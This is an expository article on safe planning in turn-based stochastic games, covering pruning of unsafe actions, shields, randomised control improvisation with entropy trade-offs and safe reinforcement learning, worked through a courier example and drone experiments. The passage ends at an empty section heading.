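# Planning in stochastic games with a hard safety constraint and a soft task objective

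## The game, the two constraints and what counts as a guarantee

A stochastic game models an agent that acts step by step in a world where the next state depends on the agent, an opponent and chance. Planning with a hard safety constraint and a soft task objective means looking for a strategy that never breaks the constraint, whatever the opponent and chance do, and that guarantees the highest probability of completing the task among all such strategies. The problem belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from mathematical models of them. Many examples of the problem come from robotics.

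In *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021) consider a delivery drone that shares its airspace with another drone. It must never collide with the other drone, and it should visit four houses within ten minutes with probability at least 0.8. Avoiding collisions is the hard constraint, so no number of deliveries can make up for a collision. Visiting the houses is the soft objective, because bad luck or obstruction by the other drone can prevent it. The general planning problem replaces the fixed 0.8 with the highest probability the drone can guarantee.

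### States, moves and chance

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model, with both players choosing at once. Raghavan describes it as a sequence of matrix games in which, at each stage, one player picks a row and the other a column, one pays the other, and their choices determine the probability of each matrix coming next. Work on safe planning more often uses a turn-based version, in which only one player moves in each state.

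A turn-based stochastic game has a starting state and a finite set of states divided between the agent and the opponent. Each state offers one or more actions, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a next state drawn from the probability distribution $P(s,a)$. Some papers, including *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026), use separate chance states instead of attaching probabilities to actions. The two formats describe the same games.

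The courier game is a small example with eight states in which a courier has to reach a goal without crashing. Returning home without delivering the parcel is a harmless failure.

| State | Who moves | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | agent | short | gate (0.9) or ledge (0.1) |
| start | agent | long | road |
| gate | opponent | clear | goal |
| gate | opponent | block | barrier |
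| barrier | agent | squeeze through | goal (0.8) or crash (0.2) |
| barrier | agent | retreat | home |
| ledge | agent | carry on (the only action) | crash |
| road | opponent | clear | goal |
| road | opponent | delay | goal (0.6) or home (0.4) |
| goal, crash, home | nobody | none | the play stays there for ever |

Both players see every move. A play is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which each step has positive probability, and a history is a finite beginning of a play, such as start, short, gate, block, barrier. A player's strategy assigns either a single action or a probability distribution over the available actions to every history that ends in one of that player's states. A deterministic strategy never randomises, and a memoryless one depends only on the current state. In the courier game, the agent has four strategies that are both deterministic and memoryless, because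 it has more than one action only at the start and at the barrier. Once both players have fixed their strategies, every event, such as reaching the goal, has a definite probability.

In their review *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) report that memoryless deterministic strategies are enough to maximise the probability of reaching a target. More complicated requirements on histories need finite memory.

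If the opponent never has more than one action, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning under uncertainty. If every action has only one possible outcome, it is an ordinary two-player game without chance.

*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) argues for including both an opponent and chance in the model, using the example of a robot arm that builds with blocks next to a person. The arm's grasp fails one time in ten, which is a matter of chance. The person has aims of their own, which a fixed table of probabilities captures badly. Treating the person as a pure adversary is too pessimistic, because somebody who always interferes can stop almost any task. Earlier work avoided this problem by capping the number of interventions. With a cap of 30, the robot would behave after the thirtieth interruption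 as though no more could come, although a person who has interrupted 30 times is, if anything, likely to do it again.

### Turning a condition on histories into a condition on states

"Visit four houses" is a condition on the whole history of the play. A planner that uses only the drone's current position cannot determine whether the task is complete, because the position does not show which houses the drone has already served. A property automaton solves this problem by following the play with a finite set of states that record just enough of the past to determine whether the property holds.

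*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) gives the construction for games with simultaneous moves, and it carries over directly to turn-based games. A labelling $L$ attaches to each game state the facts that hold there, such as "at house 2" or "collided". The automaton has finitely many states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a rule $\delta$ that gives its next state from the current one and the labels it reads. Each state of the product game is a pair $(s,q)$ of a game state $s$ and an automaton state $q$. If an action takes the game from $s$ to $s'$ with some probability, it takes the product from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with the same probability, where $q' = \delta(q, L(s'))$. Because the automaton adds no choices or randomness, each history of the original game matches exactly one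 history of the product. A strategy for the product is therefore also a strategy for the original game, with the automaton's state as its memory.

The tracker needs one bit for each of the four houses. Each bit switches from 0 to 1 when the play first visits its house and never switches back. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) call this "goal unfolding" in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*. The four bits give 16 combinations. One more automaton state records a collision and has no exit, bringing the total to 17. The ten-minute limit also needs a clock, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add a step counter that runs from zero to the deadline. If a step lasts ten seconds, the counter has 61 values and the tracker grows to 16 × 61 + 1 = 977 states. The product pairs each of these states with the possible positions of the two drones.

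In the product, both requirements concern states. Not colliding means never entering a state with the "collided" mark, which is a safety condition. Finishing the round means entering a state where all four bits are 1 before the clock runs out, which is a reachability condition. (The courier game needs no tracker, because crash and goal are already states that a play cannot leave.)

Small changes in wording can greatly change the size of the tracker. If the drone had to visit the houses in a fixed order, the tracker would need five states instead of sixteen, with one state for each number of houses visited. Visiting ten houses in any order would require 1,024 states. For requirements in linear temporal logic, a standard formal language for describing sequences of events, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a complexity that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula and only polynomial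 in the size of the game.

Some requirements, such as "recharge again and again forever", have no moment of completion. Their automata need a rule about which states recur infinitely often, usually a parity condition. Each state has a number, and a play satisfies the condition if the largest number that recurs infinitely often is even.

### Three readings of "hard"

In a stochastic game, "must hold" can mean several things. Let $C$ be the set of plays that satisfy the constraint, $\sigma$ a strategy of the agent and $\tau$ a strategy of the opponent. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) define three readings in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*.

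| Reading | What the agent's strategy $\sigma$ must achieve |
|---|---|
| sure | every play that can occur under $\sigma$ lies in $C$ |
| almost sure | $\Pr^{\sigma,\tau}(C) = 1$ for every $\tau$ |
| threshold | $\Pr^{\sigma,\tau}(C) \ge \lambda$ for every $\tau$, with $\lambda$ a stated probability |

The sure reading treats random choices as if a second opponent made them. Doyen and Guha illustrate how it differs from the almost-sure reading using a network that loses each message with probability $p$. A sender that keeps resending fails $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows, so delivery is almost sure. Delivery is not sure, because a play in which the network loses every copy is possible, although it has probability zero. Doyen and Guha write that designers typically use the sure reading for critical requirements and the almost-sure reading for good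 performance in a random environment.

The two readings coincide for "never crash". A crash happens after finitely many steps, each of positive probability, so if a strategy allows any play that crashes, some opponent can make it crash with positive probability. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues can therefore write their hard constraint as "probability at least 1" without weakening it, because every property in their framework has a deadline and any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The two readings differ for constraints that require something to happen eventually, as in the message example.

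A threshold instead allows the agent a limited amount of risk. Whether a dangerous action stays within the limit depends on what else the agent does and how the rest of the play turns out, so, as Baier and colleagues observe, such constraints are hard to describe purely locally. A sure ban on crashing is local because one can work out, state by state, which actions could leave the agent unable to rule out a crash. Pruning deletes those actions before planning starts.

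### The problem as a formula

Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, take "hard" in the strictest sense: the constraint must hold on every execution that can occur, including executions of probability zero. Write $\Sigma_{\text{sure}}(C)$ for the agent's strategies that meet this standard, and $T$ for the states in which the task is complete. The planning problem is then to find

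$$v \;=\; \sup_{\sigma \,\in\, \Sigma_{\text{sure}}(C)} \;\; \inf_{\tau} \;\; \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{reach } T)$$

together with a strategy that achieves $v$ or comes close to it.

The probability on the right of the formula is the chance of completing the task once both players have fixed their strategies. The infimum (the greatest lower bound, here in effect a minimum) selects the opponent's most damaging reply, as if the opponent knew the agent's strategy in advance. The supremum selects the agent's best safe strategy. The formula uses a supremum rather than a maximum because, under some hard constraints, the agent can get arbitrarily close to a probability without attaining it. If no safe strategy exists, the problem has no solution as it stands.

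The opponent appears in the formula twice. A strategy belongs to $\Sigma_{\text{sure}}(C)$ only if it satisfies the constraint whatever the opponent does, and the infimum then assumes the opponent behavior that is worst for the task. That behavior may differ from the behavior that would cause a violation, so a strategy that satisfies the constraint against the first may still be unsafe.

The problem is much easier when the constraint is a safety condition such as "never crash" than when it is a parity condition. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, showed that when both the constraint and the task are parity conditions and the task must succeed with probability one, deciding whether the agent has a suitable strategy is coNP-complete. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. If the task must instead succeed with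 some other given probability, the question was solved for MDPs but still open for games as of January 2026, according to Doyen and Guha. Yamauchi and Tei have since shown that this version for games is also coNP-complete when the agent may use only deterministic strategies with finite memory.

### What the courier can guarantee without the constraint

If crashing only counts as failing the task, the agent may use any strategy, and we can compute the value of the courier game by working backwards from the end. Muvvala and colleagues use the same principle for their block-building games. They combine the game with the task automaton, which leaves a reachability problem, and then use value iteration to compute the best guaranteed probability of completing the task from each state. This calculation uses the maximum over actions at the agent's states, the minimum at the opponent's states, and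 a probability-weighted average over chance outcomes.

The goal has value 1. Crash and home have value 0, and so does the ledge. The rest is arithmetic:

- barrier: max(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, 0) = 0.8, by squeezing through
- gate: min(1, 0.8) = 0.8, because the opponent blocks
- road: min(1, 0.6) = 0.6, because the opponent delays
- start: max(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0, 0.6) = max(0.72, 0.6) = 0.72, by going short

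One pass of updates is enough here because the courier never returns to an earlier state. In a game with loops, value iteration repeats the updates, and the estimates approach the true values.

An opponent that always blocks and always delays holds the courier to at most 0.72, whatever the courier does. This confirms that 0.72 is the most the courier can guarantee, and it is also the lowest value the opponent can force. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that this agreement, known as determinacy, is a general property of turn-based stochastic games with a single objective.

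The number depends heavily on which events are random and which the opponent controls. Suppose the courier had good data showing that the gate is blocked half the time and the road delayed half the time, independently of anything the courier does. The game would become an MDP, and the short route would succeed with probability 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.81, slightly better than the long route's 0.8. If the opponent instead controlled the dice as well, it could send every short trip to the ledge and every long trip home, and the courier could guarantee nothing.

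If the opponent blocks the gate, the plan that earns 0.72 crashes with probability 0.28, which is the sum of 0.1 at the ledge and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 at the barrier. Against that opponent, every failed delivery is a crash. A threshold constraint would permit this plan if it allowed a crash probability of 0.3, but not if it allowed only 0.2.

If crashes were penalized instead of forbidden, the penalty needed to prevent them would depend on the odds. Suppose the courier gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses $c$ points for a crash. Going short and squeezing through then guarantees an expected score of 0.72 − 0.28$c$, against 0.6 for the long route, so the courier chooses the short route as long as $c$ is below about 0.43. If the same advantage of 0.12 came with a crash risk of one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 120,000 to change the decision. A hard constraint doesn't require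 choosing a penalty. Going short can end in a crash, so no strategy that ever does it belongs to $\Sigma_{\text{sure}}(C)$, whatever the odds.

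## A delivery drone that must never collide

A drone that must never collide must also stay out of any position from which the other drone could force a collision, such as a dead end with the other drone at the entrance. Pruning finds these positions and deletes every action that has any chance of leading to one. In the game that remains, the planner can maximise the probability of finishing the deliveries without considering collisions.

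### Finding the safe region

$\mathrm{Succ}(s,a)$ is the set of states that follow with positive probability when a player takes action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm builds a set $U$ of unsafe states and then deletes actions.

1. Put every state that violates the constraint into $U$.
2. Add each agent state where every action has a possible successor in $U$, and each opponent state where some action has one.
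3. Repeat step 2 until no more states qualify. The states outside $U$ form the safe region $W$.
4. At each agent state in $W$, delete every action with a possible successor in $U$.

The opponent keeps all its actions. A state that play cannot leave, such as home in the courier game, counts as having a single action that leads back to that state.

Researchers call the finished set $U$ the attractor of the violating states. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that, in a game without chance, the states that have joined by round $i$ are those from which the opponent can force a violation in at most $i$ steps. In a stochastic game, the opponent may also need luck. Step 2 checks only whether an outcome is possible, so a state joins $U$ if the opponent can cause a violation from it with any positive probability.

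An efficient program looks at each transition once instead of scanning every state in every round. For each agent state, it keeps a count of the actions that still avoid $U$. When a state joins $U$, the program goes through the transitions that lead into it. If a transition starts from an opponent state, that state joins $U$ immediately. If it starts from an agent state, the program lowers that state's count by one, unless it has already done so for the same action, and adds the state to $U$ when the count reaches zero. The running time is $O(m)$, where $m$ is the number of triples $(s,a,s')$ with positive probability. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) gives the same linear bound for attractors in stochastic games.

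Two drones on a 7 × 7 grid have 49² = 2,401 pairs of positions, and combining these with the 977 states of the delivery tracker gives about 2.3 million game states. But whether a collision is avoidable depends only on where the drones are and whose turn it is, so the planner can compute the safe region in a game with 2 × 2,401 = 4,802 states and apply the result to every combination of houses visited and time elapsed.

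### Why pruning is exact

Pruning removes every unsafe strategy from the game and keeps any safe strategy that is best for the task.

**Every remaining strategy is safe.** At an agent state in $W$, at least one action has survived, since otherwise step 2 would have added the state to $U$. All possible outcomes of a surviving action lie in $W$. At an opponent state in $W$, all possible outcomes of all the opponent's actions lie in $W$, since step 2 would otherwise have added that state too. A play that starts in $W$ therefore never leaves it, and $W$ contains no violating state. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states the corresponding fact for games without chance: outside an attractor, the attacking player has no move into it and the other player always has a move that stays out.

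**Deleting these actions removes no safe strategy.** Suppose a strategy $\sigma$ takes a deleted action with positive probability after some history that can occur. That action may lead to a state $u$ in $U$. Let $i$ be the round in which $u$ joined $U$. If $i = 0$, the constraint is already broken. If $i > 0$ and $u$ belongs to the opponent, the opponent has an action that may lead to a state from an earlier round. If $i > 0$ and $u$ belongs to the agent, every action may lead to such a state. The opponent can therefore play so that, with positive probability, the round number falls at every step and reaches zero within $i$ steps. Against this opponent, $\sigma$ breaks the constraint with positive probability, so $\sigma$ is not safe.

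The second argument also gives a lower bound on the risk. If $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the game, the opponent can force a violation from $u$ with probability at least $p_{\min}^{\,i}$, whatever memory or randomisation the agent uses. If the starting state is in $U$, the agent has no safe strategy.

The proof of safety covers every play, including plays of probability zero, so it establishes the sure reading of the constraint. Settling for almost-sure safety would not save any of the deleted actions, since the two readings coincide for "never crash". In symbols, if $h = s_0 a_0 s_1 \dots s_n$ is a violating history that can occur under $\sigma$, and the opponent plays exactly the moves that appear in $h$, then

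$$\Pr(h) \;=\; \prod_{i<n,\; s_i \text{ agent}} \sigma(a_i \mid s_0 a_0 \dots s_i) \;\times\; \prod_{i<n} P(s_i,a_i)(s_{i+1}) \;>\; 0,$$

because the factors are positive and finite in number. With infinitely many factors the product can be zero, and Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, accordingly points out that "possible" and "of non-zero probability" mean the same for finite sequences of events but not for infinite ones.

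*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) reports that the formula for the almost-surely safe region is the same when both players move simultaneously as when they take turns.

### The courier game after pruning

In the courier game, $U$ initially contains only crash. The first round adds the ledge, because its only action leads to a crash, but not the barrier, because the courier can retreat from it. The second round does not add the start, because the short route may lead to the ledge but the long route avoids $U$. No other state qualifies, so $U$ = {crash, ledge} and the remaining six states are safe.

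Step 4 then deletes "short" at the start, which reaches the ledge with probability 0.1, and "squeeze through" at the barrier, which crashes with probability 0.2. Working backwards through the remaining game gives new values:

| State | Actions left | Value before pruning | Value after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| barrier | retreat | 0.80 | 0 |
| gate | clear, block (opponent) | 0.80 | 0 |
| road | clear, delay (opponent) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
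| start | long | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Pruning lowers the highest probability of success the courier can guarantee from 0.72 to 0.60. Because pruning removes all the unsafe strategies and no safe ones, 0.60 is the value $v$ of the planning problem, and the whole drop of 0.12 is due to the hard constraint.

The value would return to 0.72 only if both hazards on the short route were removed. If the ledge led home instead of to a crash, pruning would keep "short", but the courier would still have to retreat whenever the opponent blocked the gate, so the short route would guarantee nothing. If a failed squeeze ended at home but the ledge stayed dangerous, pruning would still delete "short".

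The deletions did not depend on the probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so errors in estimated probabilities cannot make the safe region wrong, as long as the model is right about which outcomes are possible. But pruning may leave nothing useful when almost any action could end badly, which is largely why threshold constraints exist.

### The pruned table as a shield

Pruning produces a table of the permitted actions for each agent state. Used at run time, this table is the classical shield. Cano Córdoba distinguishes two places to put it. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of permitted actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses, replacing any action that the table doesn't permit with one that it does. In the courier game, a post-shield would replace "short" with "long". Neither kind depends on how the agent makes its choices, so a shield can also protect an agent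 that is still learning its task.

No other shield that guarantees safety interferes less. Cano Córdoba calls a strategy that permits several actions at once maximally permissive if it allows every play that any safe strategy allows. By a classical result, a safety game with a safe strategy has exactly one maximally permissive strategy, and it is memoryless. The proof that pruning loses no safe strategy shows that the table is this strategy, since it omits an action only if no safe strategy could ever use it. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) states the rule for moves on a graph and forbids only those that leave the safe region.

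Choosing well from the table can still be difficult. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) studies how to find the smallest memoryless safe strategy. Solving the game takes polynomial time, but minimising the strategy is NP-hard.

The table also assumes that the agent knows the current state and that safety depends only on that state. Cano Córdoba relaxes the first assumption with shields for delayed observations, where the agent must choose an action knowing only which states the game may have reached. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) relaxes the second by allowing constraints on the last $k$ states. Its method still produces the maximally permissive strategy, but it has to inspect every history of fewer than $k$ states, and the number of these histories grows exponentially with $k$.

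### Choosing among many safe routes

After pruning, a drone usually has many safe strategies left, but a standard solver returns only one, often a deterministic one. This is sometimes a defect. In the example of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a regulator tests a new delivery drone by flying a second drone near it, and the planner controls the second drone. If the second drone flew the same route every time, the regulator would test only one situation. So in addition to the ban on collisions and the 0.8 for the deliveries, the specification requires the second drone to behave as unpredictably as possible.

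Problems of this type are called control improvisation problems. Fremont, Donzé and colleagues introduced them in *Control Improvisation* (2014), with applications such as generating musical improvisations that keep to given rhythmic and melodic constraints. Fremont and Seshia added an opponent in *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018). Their problem has a hard constraint, a soft constraint that must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and a randomness constraint under which no complete play may have probability above $\rho$.

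They solve it by counting. The width of a position is the number of different acceptable plays that the agent can keep open from there, whatever the opponent does. A finished play has width 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. At the agent's turn, the width is the sum of the widths that follow each action, and at the opponent's turn it is the minimum. Let $I$ be the plays that meet the hard constraint and $A$ those that also meet the soft one. A suitable strategy exists exactly when

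$$W(I) \ge \frac{1}{\rho} \quad\text{and}\quad W(A) \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\rho}.$$

Pruning removes the positions with $W(I)=0$, and the width also measures how much freedom each remaining safe position leaves. The computation takes polynomial time if finite automata describe the constraints. If formulas of linear temporal logic describe them, the problem is PSPACE-hard, even without the randomness constraint.

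Fremont and Seshia tried the method on a surveillance drone that had to visit four places on a 7 × 7 grid in 30 moves without ever colliding with a second drone. It also had to have at least a 3/4 probability of visiting no place twice. The smallest achievable $\rho$ was $2.2 \times 10^{-12}$, so the drone had at least 450 billion acceptable plays against any opponent. The hard constraint included the assumption that the second drone stays off the four places and the square between them, because it could otherwise sit on one of the places forever.

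In *Algorithmic Improvisation*, Fremont (2019) reports that the 7 × 7 grid gave an automaton with 76,834 states and took 44 seconds to solve, while a 13 × 13 grid gave 913,954 states and took 630 seconds. The finished program needed less than a millisecond to generate a route. In simulated flights, the drone visited all four places without a collision, both when the second drone flew in a fixed loop and when it chased the first.

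Fremont also points out a gap in the definition. A program that generates strings of 100 bits can keep the probability of every string at or below $2^{-50}$ and still set the first 50 bits to zero every time. Similarly, a drone could fly billions of different routes but always visit the four places in the same order, which is all someone would need to know to ambush it.

### Measuring only the agent's own randomness

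The second drone in these games is a pure opponent, and no moves are random. When some moves are random, a limit on the probability of each play no longer measures how much the agent itself randomises. For example, a courier that always goes long never randomises, but against an opponent that always delays, no play has probability above 0.6, because the courier ends up at the goal or home by chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues construct an MDP in which every strategy satisfies any limit that some strategy can satisfy, so the limit never forces the agent to randomise.

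Their framework, Entropic Reactive Control Improvisation, replaces the limit with causal entropy, which counts only the surprise in the agent's own choices, given everything that has happened so far:

$$H(\sigma,\tau) \;=\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,\tau}\Big[\sum_{t} -\ln \sigma(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the agent's turns and $h_t$ is the history before turn $t$. A fair coin toss between two actions adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a forced move adds nothing. The agent needs one strategy that, against every opponent strategy, satisfies the hard constraint with probability 1, satisfies the soft constraint with probability at least $p$, and has causal entropy of at least $h$.

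Because the step counter only increases, the game is a finite graph without loops. Pruning then takes a single backward pass, because the pass classifies all of a state's successors before it reaches that state. Finally, the planner merges the remaining end states into two, one for "task complete" and one for "task not complete".

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this step as removing the unsafe states and the transitions into and out of them. For safety, the planner must delete an entire action if any of its random outcomes is unsafe. Deleting only the transition from the start to the ledge would leave a "short" action that always reaches the gate, but the courier has no action that guarantees this.

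The deadline also matters, because in the unrolled game a state is unsafe only if a collision can still happen before time runs out. The drone may therefore end its ten minutes in a position where a collision in the eleventh is unavoidable. Similarly, Fremont notes that when windows are planned one after another, the opponent starts the next window from a new position, and the new problem may have no solution. If the safe region is computed on positions alone, with no clock, a drone that stays in it can keep avoiding collisions forever.

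### Trading success for unpredictability

With the hard constraint out of the way, the probability of success and the entropy pull against each other. In an MDP, a single number $\lambda \ge 0$, the rationality, controls the balance. The strategy $\sigma_\lambda$ maximises entropy plus $\lambda$ times the probability of success, and one more backward pass computes it:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,V_\lambda(s'), \qquad V_\lambda(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_\lambda(s,a)}, \qquad \sigma_\lambda(a \mid s) = e^{Q_\lambda(s,a) - V_\lambda(s)},$$

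with $V_\lambda = \lambda$ where the task is complete and $V_\lambda = 0$ where it has failed. This is value iteration with a smoothed maximum. As $\lambda$ grows, the strategy concentrates on the actions with the best chance of success.

The courier game shows what happens with and without pruning. Suppose the opponent always blocks and always delays, which turns the game into an MDP.

| Game | Rationality $\lambda$ | Goal | Crash | Causal entropy |
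|---|---|---|---|---|
| not pruned | 0 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| not pruned | 5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| not pruned | 20 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| not pruned | unlimited | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| pruned | any | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the courier starts by taking the short route with probability 0.65, because that route usually leads to a second choice at the barrier and so offers more entropy later. Choosing between the two options with equal probability at both states would give an entropy of only 1.01.

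The crash column shows why pruning has to come first. The formula for $\sigma_\lambda$ gives every available action a positive probability, so at any finite $\lambda$ the agent will sometimes take any unsafe action the planner has left in the game. Raising the rationality $\lambda$ doesn't help the courier, because the risky route also has the better chance of success. In the pruned game the courier has no choices left, so its behaviour is completely predictable. The drone on its grid has far more choices.

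The pairs $(p,h)$ that an agent can guarantee form a convex set. If two strategies guarantee different pairs, the agent can toss a coin before the first move to choose between them, follow the chosen strategy throughout, and guarantee the average of the two pairs. The upper edge of the set is the frontier, where increasing either success or entropy always reduces the other.

To decide whether an MDP allows a required pair $(p,h)$, the algorithm first computes the two ends of the frontier, at $\lambda = 0$ and at unlimited $\lambda$. It then doubles $\lambda$, starting from 1, until the entropy falls to $h$ or below, and narrows down $\lambda$ by bisection. Each value tried requires one backward pass. The search might run forever only if the required pair lies exactly on the frontier.

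Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that $\lambda = 100$ is nearly optimal in practice. How close it comes to optimal depends on how much the actions differ. In the unpruned courier game, the two routes differ by 0.12 in their chance of success, so the odds of choosing the better one at $\lambda = 100$ are $e^{12}$ to 1. If they differed by 0.001, the odds would be about $e^{0.1}$ to 1, which is close to even.

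### Entropy matching against an opponent

In a game, keeping the rationality $\lambda$ fixed can waste opportunities. Suppose the opponent first sends the drone to one of two junctions. Junction A has two exits and junction B has three, and only one exit at each completes the task. With $\lambda = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the drone succeeds with probability 0.80 and entropy 0.50 at A, and with probability 0.67 and entropy 0.87 at B. The opponent can choose B to lower the success probability or A to lower the entropy, so the drone can guarantee only a success probability of 0.67 and an entropy of 0.50.

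At B, however, the drone has more entropy than it needs. It can raise its rationality there to about 2.5, which lowers the entropy to 0.50 and increases the probability of success to 0.86. The guarantee improves to a success probability of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.50, with A now the worst case for success.

In entropy matching, the agent starts with some rationality and computes the entropy it would get against an opponent that minimises entropy first and success second. Whenever the opponent does something else, the agent raises its rationality until its entropy falls to that level, which increases its chance of success. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove by induction over the game graph that if any strategy can guarantee a pair $(p,h)$, some entropy-matching strategy can too.

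The planner works backwards from the end states and stores an approximate frontier for each state. At an opponent state, the agent can guarantee only the pairs it can guarantee after every opponent action, so that state's set is the intersection of its successors' sets. If the approximation is too coarse to settle whether the required pair is achievable, the planner halves the tolerance and starts again. The running time is proportional to the size of the game times $N \log N$, where $N$ is the number of rationality values the planner has to consider, times a logarithmic factor for the tolerance.

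### What the drone experiments tested

The experiments used grids from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 with four houses near the middle. The drone whose route was being planned moved without error. The other drone circled the houses clockwise or anticlockwise and, each time it reached a house, turned back with a probability between 1/100 and 1/50. An opponent may pick any probability in that range, and chance determines the rest of the drone's behaviour. Deadlines ran from 6 to 18 steps, and each drone made one move per step.

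The planner, a Python program, found randomised controllers that met their specifications. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues plot its running times on a scale that ends at 350 seconds, for games whose encodings have up to about 8,000 nodes. Running time grows roughly linearly with the size of the game, which grows roughly linearly with the deadline.

The games stayed manageable in size because the program stored each one as a binary decision diagram, a graph format that merges identical parts. For the 8 × 8 grid with 18 steps, the compressed game has 6,861 nodes. The paper compares this with a direct encoding of $(8 \times 8)^2 \times 36 \times 32$ states and gives the product as about 37,000, but it is 4,718,592. (The printed figure matches $64 \times 36 \times 16 = 36{,}864$, as if the square and a factor of 2 had been dropped.) With the correct figure, the compression is almost 700-fold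 instead of about fivefold, although some of the 4.7 million states could not be reached by any play in the time available.

For simplicity, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made collision avoidance part of the soft constraint in these runs rather than a hard one, so a collision counted as one more way of failing to deliver. They remark that this generally makes the problem harder, because the compressed games are larger. With a hard constraint, the planner can discard every unsafe state, and everything that could follow it, before searching for a good balance. With a soft constraint, it has to keep the states where a collision is possible but hasn't happened, and compute a frontier for each of them.

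Treating collision avoidance as part of the soft objective also weakens the guarantee. A controller that meets a soft threshold of 0.8 can still fail with probability up to 0.2, and those failures may be late deliveries or collisions. At any finite rationality, it also gives some probability to every action that could cause a crash. The framework can enforce a hard ban on collisions through its pruning step, but these experiments did not measure planning time with such a ban. Fremont's surveillance flights did include one, on grids of up to 13 × 13 in the timing tests, but in a game without chance.

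## Learning the task inside the pruned game

Pruning depends on which transitions can occur, but not on their probabilities or on the task. An agent can therefore delete its unsafe actions first and then find by trial and error which remaining actions serve the task best, without breaking the safety constraint while it learns.

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for learning the task. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned more. Without pruning, it learns that an action is dangerous only by taking it and suffering the result. Suppose the courier begins by choosing with equal odds at the start and at the barrier, while the opponent always blocks and always delays. Half the trips begin with "short", and each of these crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.19, so a thousand practice trips produce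 about 95 crashes. If a planner deletes "short" and "squeeze through" before practice begins, no trips crash.

### Prune first, learn second

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) turns this idea into a method for turn-based games without chance. The designers know the rules of the game and the constraint, but not the reward. For example, a self-driving car must never run a red light, but its passengers' preferences become known only once it is driving them.

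The first step prunes the game, and the second runs a learning algorithm called maximin-Q in what is left. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the worst-case total reward that follows each action, and corrects it after every move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\,\big], \qquad V(s') = \begin{cases}\max_b Q(s',b) & \text{if the agent moves in } s'\\ \min_b Q(s',b) & \text{if the opponent moves in } s'\end{cases}$$

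The step size $\alpha$ controls how far one observation shifts the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less.

The minimum is there to give the agent a guarantee. Ordinary Q-learning treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it estimates how well a strategy does against the opponent the agent has met. With ordinary Q-learning, a courier whose opponent delayed half of its long trips would estimate its chance of success at 0.8, although it can guarantee only 0.6. Maximin-Q learns the value 0.6, provided the opponent delays often enough for the courier to learn the consequences. Safety doesn't depend on this experience, because pruning already accounts for every opponent.

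Wen and colleagues prove that the learned strategy converges to the best one the constraint allows if the constraint consists of a condition on the starting state and a rule about each state and its successor. "Never be in the same cell as the other robot" has this form. For such constraints, the first step takes time linear in the number of transitions.

In the experiments, two robots took turns moving on a square grid. The agent had to avoid collisions and earned 1 point whenever it stood diagonally next to the other robot, a rule it had to discover from the rewards. On a 3 × 3 grid, pruning took 0.1 seconds and learning took 4 seconds. On a 10 × 10 grid, with 19,440 states, a laptop needed 300 seconds for pruning and 772 seconds for learning, which took 15.6 million updates. On the 4 × 4 grid, the learned values settled at 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. These equal the upper limits $0.9^k/(1-0.9)$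 for a robot that needs $k$ = 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps to reach its first diagonal position, so the learned strategy was optimal.

The optimality proof depends on the first step keeping every acceptable strategy. That fails for constraints that require something to happen again and again. When the agent on the 3 × 3 grid also had to keep returning to one of two corners, the best reward it learned within the software's permissive strategy was 5.74, against an upper limit of 10. Wen and colleagues then replaced "again and again" with a deadline for each return, which is a safety condition. The reward rose to 8.09 with the tightest deadline and 9.86 with the loosest, but learning with the loosest took 276 seconds instead of about 10.

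### Filtering before or after the choice

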